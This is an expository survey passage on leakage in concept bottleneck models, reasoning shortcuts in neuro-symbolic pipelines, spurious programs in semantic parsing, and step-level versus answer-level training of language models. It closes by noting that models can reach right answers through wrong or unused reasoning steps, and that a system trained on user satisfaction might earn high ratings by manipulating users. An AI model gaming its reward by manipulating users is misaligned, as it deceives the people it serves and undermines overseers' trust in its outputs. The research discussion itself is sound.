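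The scores helped because a classifier's confidence depends on how far an image lies from the decision boundary. Some digits look more like a 4 than others, and the score for "is a 4" varies with that resemblance even when it stays on the correct side of the boundary. Mahinpei and colleagues correlated the scores with the images' first principal component, the direction in which the images vary most. The correlation was −0.72 for the "is a 4" score and −0.67 for the "is a 5" score. That component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports leakage even with empty concepts.

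In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used meaningless concepts, each defined by a random plane through the space of pixel values, with "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. With 100 such concepts, β predicted the parity of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 with 92.4% accuracy from the soft scores and 78.3% from yes-or-no values. They present the second figure as a sign that rounding doesn't stop leakage, which seems too strong, because even correct answers to 100 random yes-or-no questions about an image give a good deal of information about which digit it shows. The 14-point difference between the two figures is better evidence of leakage.

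### Label accuracy above the ceiling

Leakage can push label accuracy above what the true concepts allow. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data with three independent yes-or-no concepts, each true half the time, and a label of 1 if at least two are true. They then trained a joint model with outputs for only two of the concepts. If those two agree, they determine the label. If they differ, which happens half the time, the label depends on the missing concept, and a guess is right half the time. Predicting both concepts perfectly therefore gives at most 75% label accuracy.

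The joint model exceeded 90%. The paper also reports the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The joint model's AUC for the label was 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the two true concepts. The extractor had encoded the missing concept in its two scores, each of which predicted that concept with an AUC of about 0.75. The scores still predicted their own concepts with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.98, so they would have passed a concept check.

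This gives developers an easy test. They can train a strong predictor on the true concepts alone and compare its label accuracy with the pipeline's. If the pipeline does better by more than chance, its concept scores must contain information beyond the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used models with a single concept to similar effect and concluded that joint training had left no real bottleneck. But the test can't rule out leakage. When the true concepts determine the label, as in the driving example, no pipeline can exceed the accuracy achievable from those concepts, however much its scores leak.

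### Interventions

An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with the true one while the model is in use, then recomputes the label. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can set that concept to 0 and read off the new grade. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts reduced the label error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model gained most from a full correction, as expected, because its output function had learned from true concepts.

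The leaking driving model shows how an intervention can fail. In a scene with only a pedestrian, an inspector sees a "red light" score of 0.4 and sets it to the true value, 0. The output function treats 0 as an empty road, so the car drives on. If the four kinds of scene were equally common, correcting every concept in every scene would lower label accuracy from 100% to 75%, because the corrections remove extra information that β had learned to use.

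Koh and colleagues saw a mild case of this. When they gave the concepts a weight of only λ = 0.01 in the knee task, replacing predicted concepts with true ones made the predicted grades slightly less accurate. For the birds, β takes raw scores with no fixed range, so they entered the 95th percentile of the training scores for "yes" and the 5th for "no". When β received probabilities instead, the joint model responded better to corrections, but its label error without them rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. They concluded that label and concept accuracy together don't determine how well interventions will work.

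Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give a starker case. They trained two joint models on computer-generated images of simple shapes, one with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.01. Both had a concept accuracy of 1.000 and a label accuracy of 1.000. To compare them, they used an intervention score:

S_int = (label accuracy of an output function trained on true concepts) − (label accuracy of the model after every concept is replaced by its true value).

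A score of 0 means the model uses true concepts as well as it could. The first model scored 0.000 and the second 0.674. Since the true concepts determine the label in this task, the second model's accuracy fell from 100% to about 33% when it received the true concepts. Neither held-out score revealed this difference.

A common remedy is to pass *hard* concepts to β, which *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defines by rounding each score at 0.5. In the driving example, rounding turns 0.4 into 0, so the "red light" output no longer encodes the pedestrian. If β is also trained independently, it has nothing to exploit, because it has only seen true values of 0 and 1.

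### Measuring leakage

Interventions reveal leakage only when it does damage, and they don't show which concept leaks. Parisini and colleagues therefore measure leakage directly with information theory. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits. The mutual information I(c; y) is how much knowing c reduces that uncertainty.

They distinguish leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. The concepts-task leakage of concept i compares how much the predicted and the true concept reveal about the label:

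CTL_i = max(0, [I(c_i; y) − I(g_i; y)] / H(y)).

Interconcept leakage compares how much two predicted concepts reveal about each other with how much the true ones do:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) · H(c_j)) − I(g_i; g_j) / √(H(g_i) · H(g_j))).

If the four scenes in the driving model are equally common, the label's entropy is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether there is really a red light removes 0.31 bits, or 38%. The leaking score removes all 0.81 bits, so the CTL of "red light" is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. True red lights and pedestrians are independent, but the "red light" score distinguishes an empty street from one with a pedestrian, so its ICL is 0.5/√1.5 ≈ 0.41.

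Across eight test settings, the correlation with the intervention score ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL and from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL. For an older measure, which trains extra networks to predict each concept from the other concepts' scores, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL and ICL are useful for ranking models, but at the lower end of their ranges they leave most of the variation in intervention performance unexplained. Both examine concepts one at a time or in pairs, so they can miss label information that appears only when β combines several scores.

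Parisini and colleagues then used the measures to look for causes of leakage. Raising λ reduced leakage, but only down to a minimum above zero. Removing some of the annotated concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Restricting β to a linear function when the true rule wasn't linear increased it in 7 of 9. For example, a linear β can't compute XOR from two bits, so joint training favors an extractor that computes XOR itself and encodes the result in a concept score.

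Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, propose a single quantity for the whole set of concepts:

I(y; c | g) = H(y | g) − H(y | c, g).

Leakage is the information about the label that the predicted concepts c add beyond what all the true concepts g provide. The estimate comes from training one classifier to predict the label from g and another to predict it from g and c together, then subtracting the second classifier's average log loss from the first's. In the task with a missing concept, the two true concepts leave half a bit of uncertainty about the label, so a pipeline that always predicts the label correctly must leak that half bit.

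The estimate mostly rose and fell as it should in tests on synthetic data with 30 controlled levels of leakage, though the result depended on the type of classifier. Some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

The two approaches can give very different results. In the driving example, the true concepts determine the label, so H(y | g) and the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues are both 0. But the CTL of "red light" is 0.62, and a correction sends the car towards a pedestrian. A developer with a complete set of concepts should use the measures of Parisini and colleagues. When concepts are missing, the conditional measure isolates how much of the label comes from outside the annotated set.

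### The case for allowing leakage

Most research treats leakage as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) objects that nearly every real set of concepts is incomplete. If the annotators of an animal dataset didn't record scales, a model restricted to their concepts will be poor at recognising reptiles. Few people will use a model that is much less accurate than the alternative, so the missing information has to reach the label by some other route.

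Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* when it meets two conditions. Split each concept's representation into a part c_i that interventions change and a residual r_i that they leave alone. *Sufficiency* requires the residuals to hold everything about the label that the true concepts lack:

I(y; r | g) ≈ I(y; x | g).

*Localisation* requires that c_i, given the rest of the representation, add as much information about the label as the true concept g_i adds given the other true concepts. To encourage both properties, the paper adds a term L_int to the training loss. L_int is the label loss after every predicted concept has been replaced by the true one.

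The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. A *hybrid* model, which passes 500 unlabelled values to β alongside the concepts, reached 73.3% label accuracy when trained with a strong L_int term, compared with 47.6% for an independent model that used only the concepts. Their concept AUCs were almost equal, at 93.7% and 93.9%, and the hybrid also did better under interventions. This disproves the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. Without L_int, similar models hardly responded to corrections.

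It is harder to tell whether the hybrid is equally interpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights that each model's linear output function gives to a species. On average, the hybrid and the independent model shared 4.3 of the five, about as many as two independent models with different random starts (4.5). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0. The hybrid thus relies on much the same concepts as the independent model, but 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the 26 points of extra accuracy must come from unnamed values.

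Good performance under interventions is also limited evidence about the extractor. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with L_int and no concept loss, and it responded well to interventions although its own outputs predicted the concepts with an AUC of only 81%. L_int trains β on true concepts, so supplying true concepts at test time mainly tests β.

Parisini and colleagues suggest that a task with missing concepts may be unsuitable for a concept-based model. They imagine a system that recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as the grade of the tumour. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and the model's "tumour grade" score could encode signs of that too. If a doctor then corrected the grade, the recommendation would change for reasons unrelated to the grade. A hybrid model would keep the signs of spread in a separate channel,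 which makes the correction safer, but the doctor still couldn't check them. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage explains no more and is far less accurate. That reply is fair if the only choice is between the two models, but a hospital can also decide to use neither.

### Correcting only some of the concepts

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) show that the two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee safe interventions. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the label loss by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency almost holds.

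Suppose the label equals a single yes-or-no concept whose two values are equally common. The extractor misreads the concept in a random 5% of images, and the residual is 1 for exactly those images. The output function β flips the concept whenever the residual is 1, so every label is right. Both conditions hold exactly. If a user corrects a misread concept, the residual stays at 1 and β flips the corrected value, so every correction turns a right label into a wrong one.

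Training with L_int would remove this fault, because it penalises wrong labels after a full correction. But L_int doesn't constrain the label when a user corrects only some concepts, which is the normal case in a model with a hundred concepts. Verghese and colleagues report that L_int doesn't reliably prevent harm from such partial corrections when concepts are missing.

Symmetric rules can cause the same harm with no missing concepts and no leakage. For example, if the rule is XOR and the extractor flips both bits, every label is right both before any correction and after both bits are corrected, so L_int has nothing to penalise. Correcting only one bit makes every label wrong. Verghese and colleagues propose adding a loss term that penalises any increase in label loss as corrections are made one at a time. They report that combining it with L_int made harmful partial corrections much rarer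 and smaller while preserving label and concept accuracy.

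## Experiments with accurate labels and wrong concepts

Researchers test whether trained networks learn the available shortcuts by training a pipeline on labels alone and then scoring its concepts. Most of these experiments date from 2023 and 2024. The scores below are percentages, averaged over repeated training runs, usually ten.

### Digit sums with missing pairs

In their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues trained three systems on MNIST-EvenOdd, in which the even digits occur in only four sums and the odd digits in four others. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks computed the label with the addition rule. In the third system, Semantic Loss, a small extra network predicted the sum, and training penalised outputs that broke the rule. All three used a shared extractor, with 6,720 training examples and 960 test examples. These are their F1 scores:

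| System | Labels | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Semantic Loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |

A guess would be right about one time in ten, so digit scores this low can't come from random errors. They do fit the offsets that the sums allow, since any offset other than 0 makes all five even digits or all five odd digits wrong. A run that read either half correctly would score a third or more, so practically every run misread all ten digits. Of the 36 readings that fit the sums, 25 misread every digit. If training picked one of the 36 at random, ten such runs in a row would occur less than 3% of the time, so training seems to have favoured the wrong readings. (The paper's appendix counts 49 readings, because it allows seven offsets for each half instead of six.)

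For each system, the paper also shows a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the model read each true digit as each possible value, for the run with the best label score. The matrices for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks show only three digits in use. The eight sums have just three different values, 6, 10 and 12, and three digits are enough to produce them. Only two of the 35 shortcuts manage this:

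| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read with 2, 4 and 6 only | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Read with 3, 5 and 7 only | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Both systems merged digits instead of swapping them, although nothing in the labels favoured merging. The experimenters had chosen settings such as the learning rate by label score on a validation set. This is the usual practice, but it gave them no way to avoid the merging.

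### Wrong concepts in later tasks

Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks without keeping all the earlier data. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, Marconato and colleagues built two task sequences with shortcuts and trained DeepProbLog on them. The first task in the digit sequence has the even digits in the same four sums as before, and the second has the odd digits in every possible pair. In the object sequence, each image shows two objects, and the label indicates whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. The object sequence has five tasks, each with two colours and two shapes that don't occur in the other tasks.

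Models trained this way tend to forget earlier tasks, so replay methods mix some stored examples into later training. One such method, DER++, stores each example's label and the model's earlier output for that example. COOL, which the paper introduces, also stores the concepts the model predicted. The table gives accuracies after the last task, and its final column covers combinations that no task contained.

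| Sequence | Method | Examples with concept labels | Labels | Concepts | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DER++ | none | 36.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Digits | DER++ | 10% | 82.1 | 49.4 | 5.0 |
| Digits | COOL | 10% | 70.7 | 80.2 | 57.1 |
| Objects | DER++ | none | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| Objects | DER++ | 10% | 81.3 | 20.1 | 28.4 |
| Objects | COOL | 10% | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

Without concept labels, training on the digits was unstable, and DER++'s label accuracy had a standard deviation of 22 points. With concept labels for a tenth of the examples, DER++ got 82% of the sums right but only half the digits. It tended to read a 4 as a 9, which the paper attributes to their similar shapes. The four sums then force the familiar shortcut, which shifts every even digit up or down by 5.

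The concept labels from the first task don't prevent this, because DER++ stores nothing about the digits. While the network is learning to recognise a 9 in the second task, it can start reading 4 + 6 as 9 + 1, even though it had already learned to read those digits correctly, because the sum still matches the stored label 10.

On new pairs, this shortcut would make the sum of an even and an odd digit off by 5, and the sum of most pairs of even digits off by 10. Only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 would be correct. Counting both orders, these make up 4 of the 67 pairs left out of training, or 6%, close to the 5.0% that DER++ scored.

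DER++ has 11 points higher label accuracy than COOL on the digits, so anyone choosing by that measure would have preferred it. On the objects, DER++ without concept labels and COOL with them have nearly the same label accuracy, 85.5% and 85.2%, but score 23% and 92% on new combinations. Two colour outputs are enough for any one task, so the model can reuse the same two for the next pair of colours. Reading both grey and green as "grey" causes no errors on the training labels, because no training image shows a grey object next to a green one. The new test images put objects from different tasks side by side. All 300 show objects that differ in both colour and shape, and a model that has merged colours and shapes often classifies such objects as the same.

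The paper includes a control sequence of nine tasks on digits, without shortcuts. DeepProbLog, with a replay method called DER and no concept labels, reached 68.3% accuracy on labels and 81.3% on digits. Forgetting still lowered accuracy, but here the digits were more accurate than the sums, as one would expect when a sum needs two correct digits. Continual training alone therefore doesn't explain the gap in the other two sequences.

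### Driving scenes

In their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues studied the same question on real photographs from BDD-OIA. They gave DeepProbLog traffic rules that link 21 yes-or-no concepts to four actions: moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. They compared it with two systems that had concept labels. For "concepts first", they trained the extractor on concept labels alone, then froze it and applied the rules. The other system, CBM-AUC, is a concept bottleneck model with some additional unlabelled concepts and a learned output function.

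| System | Concept labels in training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | no | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Concepts first | yes | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC | yes | 70.8 | 62.1 |

DeepProbLog's action score is only 71, so some of its concept errors are probably ordinary mistakes that also cause wrong actions. The other two systems give a rough idea of how many, since their extractors reach concept scores of about 60 on the same images. DeepProbLog's concept score is 21 points lower, even though its action score is the highest of the three.

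In the table, "concepts first" predicts concepts much better than DeepProbLog but scores 6.6 points lower on actions, even though both apply the same rules. Its extractor still makes mistakes, and the rules turn many of them into wrong actions. DeepProbLog learned whatever concept values led to the right action. A developer choosing between them by held-out label accuracy would therefore pick the one with worse concepts.

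The confusion matrices show that, for some actions, DeepProbLog predicted the same combination of concepts for every scene, whatever was on the road. The invented driving model that reports every hazard as a red light behaves the same way, so it is a plausible example.

The extractor was a small network that received features from an object detector already trained on everyday photographs and a large collection of driving scenes. Good visual features evidently weren't enough to make the extractor learn the intended concepts.

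The concept scores also reflect annotation errors. In many images whose label allowed a left turn, annotators had marked the concepts that permit the turn as absent. Even models trained with concept labels collapsed on this action.

### Five models on the rsbench tasks

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, widened the comparison to five models and three tasks from rsbench. One task is again MNIST-EvenOdd. In Kand-Logic, each example is a set of small pictures, each with three coloured shapes, and the label indicates whether the pictures share a pattern, such as every picture having three different colours. SDD-OIA is a computer-generated version of BDD-OIA in which experimenters control what appears in each scene.

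DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks were given the rule but no concept labels. The concept bottleneck model had to learn the rule and was given concept labels for only 100 examples in the digit task, 20 in Kand-Logic and about 700 in the driving task. The other two models were an ordinary neural network and a network that used features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on captioned images. Neither has a concept stage, so the experimenters estimated their concepts afterwards with TCAV, which searches a network's internal activity for a direction that corresponds to a given concept.

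Each cell in the middle columns gives the F1 score for labels and then for concepts. The last column gives label scores on driving scenes under a changed rule that lets the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

| Model | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | SDD-OIA | SDD-OIA, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
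| Concept bottleneck | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
| Neural network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| Network on CLIP features | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that every task induced shortcuts in every model. The table doesn't fully support this, because a shortcut requires correct labels. The concept bottleneck model had a label score of 36 on Kand-Logic, so it hadn't learned the task, and its concept score was higher than its label score. The researchers also note that reasoning shortcuts are not well defined for networks that have no explicit rule, and that TCAV can add noise, so a low concept score for those networks may be partly due to the measurement. The clearest cases of shortcuts are DeepProbLog on the digits and on Kand-Logic, though its label score on Kand-Logic varied considerably between runs.

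The digit results also show how much a label score depends on the set-up. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98 on labels in the 2023 experiment and 66 here, on nominally the same task. The digit score was close to zero both times.

The paper measures merging by *concept collapse*, the share of possible concept values that a model never outputs. Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.70 on the digits, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so nearly every run used three of the ten digits, as many as in the earlier confusion matrix. DeepProbLog used about four on average. Merging is therefore a regular result of training on this task.

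All five models did worse under the new driving rule, but those with lower concept scores didn't consistently lose more. The network on CLIP features had the lowest concept score and lost 9 points, while the concept bottleneck model had the highest and lost 15. This supports the claim that these models transfer badly, but it is weak evidence that poor concepts are the reason. The continual-learning experiments are stronger evidence for that, because the shortcut there predicts which pairs fail and almost exactly how many.

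CLIP is the only large pretrained model among the five, and it was paired with a network that predicts labels directly, so its results don't show whether a pipeline with a fixed rule would learn better concepts from a large pretrained model's features. The closest test is the BDD-OIA experiment, where features from a pretrained detector were not enough for the pipeline to learn the right concepts.

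### SATNet and visual Sudoku

An earlier, better-known case involved a misunderstanding about where the concepts came from. SATNet is a network layer that learns logical rules from examples. In 2019 its developers, Po-Wei Wang and colleagues, connected it to an image network and trained the two together on 9,000 Sudoku puzzles. Each input was 81 MNIST images, with a 0 for each empty cell, and each label was the completed grid. The pipeline solved 63.2% of 1,000 test puzzles.

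The developers put the best possible result at 74.8%. An average puzzle has 36.2 given digits, and a classifier that reads each correctly with probability 0.992 reads them all correctly with probability 0.992^36.2 ≈ 0.748. The work won an honourable mention for best paper at a leading machine-learning conference. It appeared to show that a network could learn from solved puzzles alone both what the digits look like and how Sudoku works.

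In *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (first released in 2020), Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2023) found digit labels hidden in the training procedure. The training loss compared SATNet's whole output with the completed grid, which contains the given digits as well as the missing ones. This does no harm when the puzzle comes as numbers, because SATNet copies the given digits unchanged and their part of the loss is zero. When the puzzle comes as images, SATNet copies the image network's predictions instead, so the loss trains the image network on the correct digit for each picture.

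After Chang and colleagues removed the given cells from the loss, the pipeline solved 0% of both training and test puzzles, and its image network recognised digits no better than chance. Accuracy on puzzles entered as numbers stayed at 97.6%. Even with the leaked labels, eight of ten runs failed completely, so average test accuracy was only 11.9%. In the two successful runs, SATNet began to solve puzzles only after the image network had learned to classify digits.

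The labels were wrong as soon as the leak was closed, so this was not a reasoning shortcut. Sudoku's rules still hold if the digits are renamed, but this network hadn't learned to tell the digits apart at all. The original score correctly measured how many puzzles the pipeline solved, but it couldn't be used to tell that the pipeline had learned its digits from digit labels.

In *Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet*, Topan, Rolnick and Si (2021) fixed the failure that Chang and colleagues found. They added a self-supervised pre-training stage, which learns from the images without labels. They report that SATNet then reaches full accuracy in a harder set-up that rules out leaked labels, and that a "proofreading" method improves it further. So the failure came from the way SATNet was trained, and solved puzzles can be enough to learn from.

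### How often training finds a shortcut

The best data on frequency come from a separate experiment in the 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues used two tasks in which every combination of concepts occurs, the parity of three bits and the sum of two digits. The extractor received the whole input at once, which makes shortcuts possible in both. For each system they kept training new models until 30 of them gave the correct labels a likelihood of at least 0.95, and then counted those that had learned a shortcut:

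| Task | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sum of two digits | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |

(No whole number of runs out of 30 gives 82.9%, but 29 out of 35 does.) The experiment was repeated with extractors that process each part of the input separately, which rules out every shortcut in these two tasks. The share was then 0% throughout.

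For the digit sums, one DeepProbLog run in 30 and about one Semantic Loss run in six learned the intended digits. Both rates are far above chance, since a random choice among all the relabellings that give perfect labels would almost never produce the intended digits. Training therefore favours the intended digits here, but much too weakly to rely on.

In another task from the same paper, by contrast, none of the 30 runs, ten for each of three systems, learned the correct digits. The data contain only the pairs 0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3, and a shared extractor can fit the sums with only two readings. One is correct, and the other reads 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4. All three systems scored 0.0 on digits. Semantic Loss still scored 99.5 on labels, while the other two got only about two-thirds of the labels right because they adopted the wrong reading for 0, 1 and 2 but did not read 3 as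 4.

When the labels are products of the same pairs, a model must read the 0 correctly to get every label right, but it can swap the 1 and the 3 and read the 2 as any digit, because the 2 is only ever multiplied by 0. DeepProbLog scored 100 on labels and 37.6 on digits, and its confusion matrix shows that it read only the 0 correctly. Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.1 on labels and 78.1 on digits, and misread only the 2. The digit scores had standard deviations of just 0.2 and 0.4 between runs, so each system probably reached much the same solution every time. Agreement between runs with different random starting weights therefore wouldn't show whether either model had read the digits correctly.

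These percentages don't measure what share of working pipelines contain shortcuts. The experimenters chose or built the tasks because they allowed shortcuts, and in the frequency experiment they discarded every run that failed to learn the labels. Apart from BDD-OIA, the inputs are handwritten digits or computer-generated scenes, and most of the extractors are small networks.

Later benchmark results show the same pattern. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability* (2025), DeepProbLog again predicted labels accurately but digits poorly on the parity task, which has shortcuts. Xu's (2026) sum and product tasks, which have no systematic shortcuts, produced only scattered masked errors. Measurements from pipelines in everyday use remain scarce because few projects have the concept labels they require.

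## Right answers from wrong steps in language and sequence models

In the pipelines described so far, the label depends on the concept stage, even when the concept scores leak extra information. Other systems have a looser intermediate stage. A question-answering system may write and run a small program, a language model may write out its reasoning before the answer, and a network that predicts sequences has only an internal state.

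A language model's answer need not depend on its written steps, because the network can also use the question and its own internal computation. If a step is wrong but the answer is right, either the answer depended on the step and a later error cancelled the first, or the model never used the step. In the first case, the same mistake will probably make other answers wrong. In the second, correcting the step wouldn't change the answer, and the written reasoning doesn't explain it.

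### Programs that return the right answer by accident

A semantic parser translates a question into a program, which a computer runs on a data source to get the answer. Because the answer comes only from running the program, the program is always used, and the only concern is whether it is wrong. Developers often train parsers on questions and answers without any correct programs.

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied what such training leaves open, using 14,152 questions about Wikipedia tables. One of their examples is the question "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", with this table:

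| Year | Event | Time | Finish | Venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 400 m | 47.12 | 2nd | Hungary |
| 2003 | 400 m | 46.69 | 1st | Finland |
| 2005 | 400 m | 46.62 | 11th | Germany |
| 2007 | relay | 182.05 | 1st | Thailand |
| 2008 | relay | 180.32 | 7th | China |

A correct program selects the rows with a first place, takes the one lowest in the table and returns its venue, Thailand. A program that takes the first-place row with the longest time also returns Thailand, as does one that takes the first relay in the table. Programs like these two, which return the right answer but don't express the question's meaning, are called *spurious*.

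Pasupat and Liang listed every program up to a fixed size that returned the right answer, and found an average of about 25,000 per question. They had written a correct program by hand for 252 questions, and for these an average of about 3,000 programs behaved the same way as the correct one. The two averages come from different sets of questions, so they are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that nearly nine in ten of the programs with the right answer were spurious.

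To separate the correct programs from the rest, they redrew the cells in each table column at random, but kept sorted columns in order and kept anything the question mentioned. In one altered version of the table above, the first-place finishes are Germany in 2003, with a time of 180.32, and China in 2005, with a time of 47.12. The first relay is Finland in 2001. The correct program now returns China, the program that finds the longest time returns Germany, and the one that finds the first relay returns Finland.

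In "Inferring Logical Forms from Denotations", Pasupat and Liang generated 30 altered tables per question, picked the five that would best separate the programs that gave the right answer on the original table, and asked crowd workers for the answers. With error-free answers, five tables would have ruled out 98.3% of the spurious programs. But the workers made mistakes. Their answers eliminated every program for 11.3% of the questions and the correct programs for another 9%. For the remaining questions, the answers ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs.

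Spurious programs are easier to expose than reasoning shortcuts because they usually rely on a coincidence in one table. A parser that learned to read "last" as "slowest" would do badly on held-out questions about other tables. *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables* (2015) notes that longer programs produce more accidental matches, but that a parser can learn to avoid them as it sees more examples.

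New tables don't expose a wrong program if the coincidence that makes its answers right also holds in them. For example, one program might pick the first-place row nearest the bottom of the table, and another the first-place row with the latest year. They agree on every table in date order, so ordinary held-out questions about such tables can't distinguish them. Pasupat and Liang's altered tables couldn't either, because sorted columns stayed sorted. A tester would need tables in some other order.

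### Modules that do not do their named jobs

A neural module network runs a program in which each operation is a small trained network, called a module. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program finds the dogs in an image, filters them for black ones, counts both groups and compares the counts. In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether the modules do these jobs. In their main task, the network had to judge whether a sentence about two photographs is true or false. They supplied a correct program for every sentence and, in the basic version, trained the modules on the true-or-false labels alone.

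For 536 examples, they then marked the image regions that each module should have selected. The module score below is an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, but the highest possible score here is 0.89 because the modules can choose only from regions proposed by a separate object detector.

| Version | Label accuracy | Module score |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
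| Counting module that also allows for overlapping regions | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with both remedies described below | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Random guessing would get half the labels right, so all four versions make many ordinary mistakes, and some of the module errors occur on sentences that the network also mislabeled. But the modules perform worst by far in the version with the highest label accuracy.

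The flexible counting module receives the visual features of each region as well as the probabilities from the earlier modules, so it can find the objects itself. In one example it correctly counted three objects even though the "find" module gave meaningless probabilities to most regions, so it evidently didn't need the "find" step.

One module can also do another's work. The network represents each word by a vector that carries information from the rest of the sentence, which is a form of leakage. Given "red car", a module meant to find all cars may find only the red ones, which leaves the "red" filter with nothing to remove. For a sentence about llamas eating, the "find llamas" module selected none of the llamas in the picture. Subramanian and colleagues think it was selecting for llamas that were eating.

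The remedies were to hide the other words from each module, to train the "find" and "filter" modules beforehand on images with annotated regions, and to use a less flexible counter. Together they raised the module score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered label accuracy by 2.5 points.

The evidence is mixed on whether better modules make a network more reliable on new kinds of question. When Subramanian and colleagues tested longer programs and new combinations of modules on the photographs, the network with the worst modules tended to do best. For questions about written passages, they trained a network on "maximum" and "greater than" and tested it on "minimum" and "less than". Supervising the modules raised its F1 score on that test from 32.3 to 78.3. The results may differ because a counter that can ignore the earlier modules is also unaffected by their mistakes.

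### Training on answers and training on steps

Language models write their intermediate steps in ordinary sentences, so people can check the steps and train models on them. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training with feedback on the steps to training with feedback on the final answer. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and school-level word problems with whole-number answers.

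For *outcome-based* training, the model generated 96 solutions to each problem, and the experimenters trained it on those that ended in the right answer, whatever the steps. They repeated this several times. The only human solutions this model was given were five worked examples in its prompt. For *process-based* training, the experimenters trained the model to reproduce complete solutions written by people.

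In testing, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The experimenters chose one either by majority vote on the final answer or with a *reward model*, a second network that scores solutions. Human raters then looked for mistakes in 200 solutions per model that had the right final answer.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Wrong steps among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
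| Process-based | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |

With majority voting, the outcome-based and process-based models differ by about one point on final answers, but 19.8% of the outcome-based model's right answers come from solutions with a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for the process-based model. As a share of all problems, that is about 15% and 9%, respectively.

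The raters often disagreed, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The two rates are 7.9% and 4.8% if a step counts as wrong only when both raters marked it wrong, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one rater is enough.

The reward model in the table was trained with each step labelled only by whether the whole solution reached the right final answer. Yet its predictions agreed with human judgements of the steps 85% of the time, and with the kind of label it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a good step is easier for a network than working out the final answer. When they trained the outcome-based model using such a reward model instead of the answer check, the share of right answers with a wrong step fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

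A network can therefore learn a lot about intermediate steps from answer labels, at least where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. Uesato and colleagues expect this to hold better in mathematics than in other domains. For instance, a system trained on user satisfaction may get a high rating because it manipulated the user.

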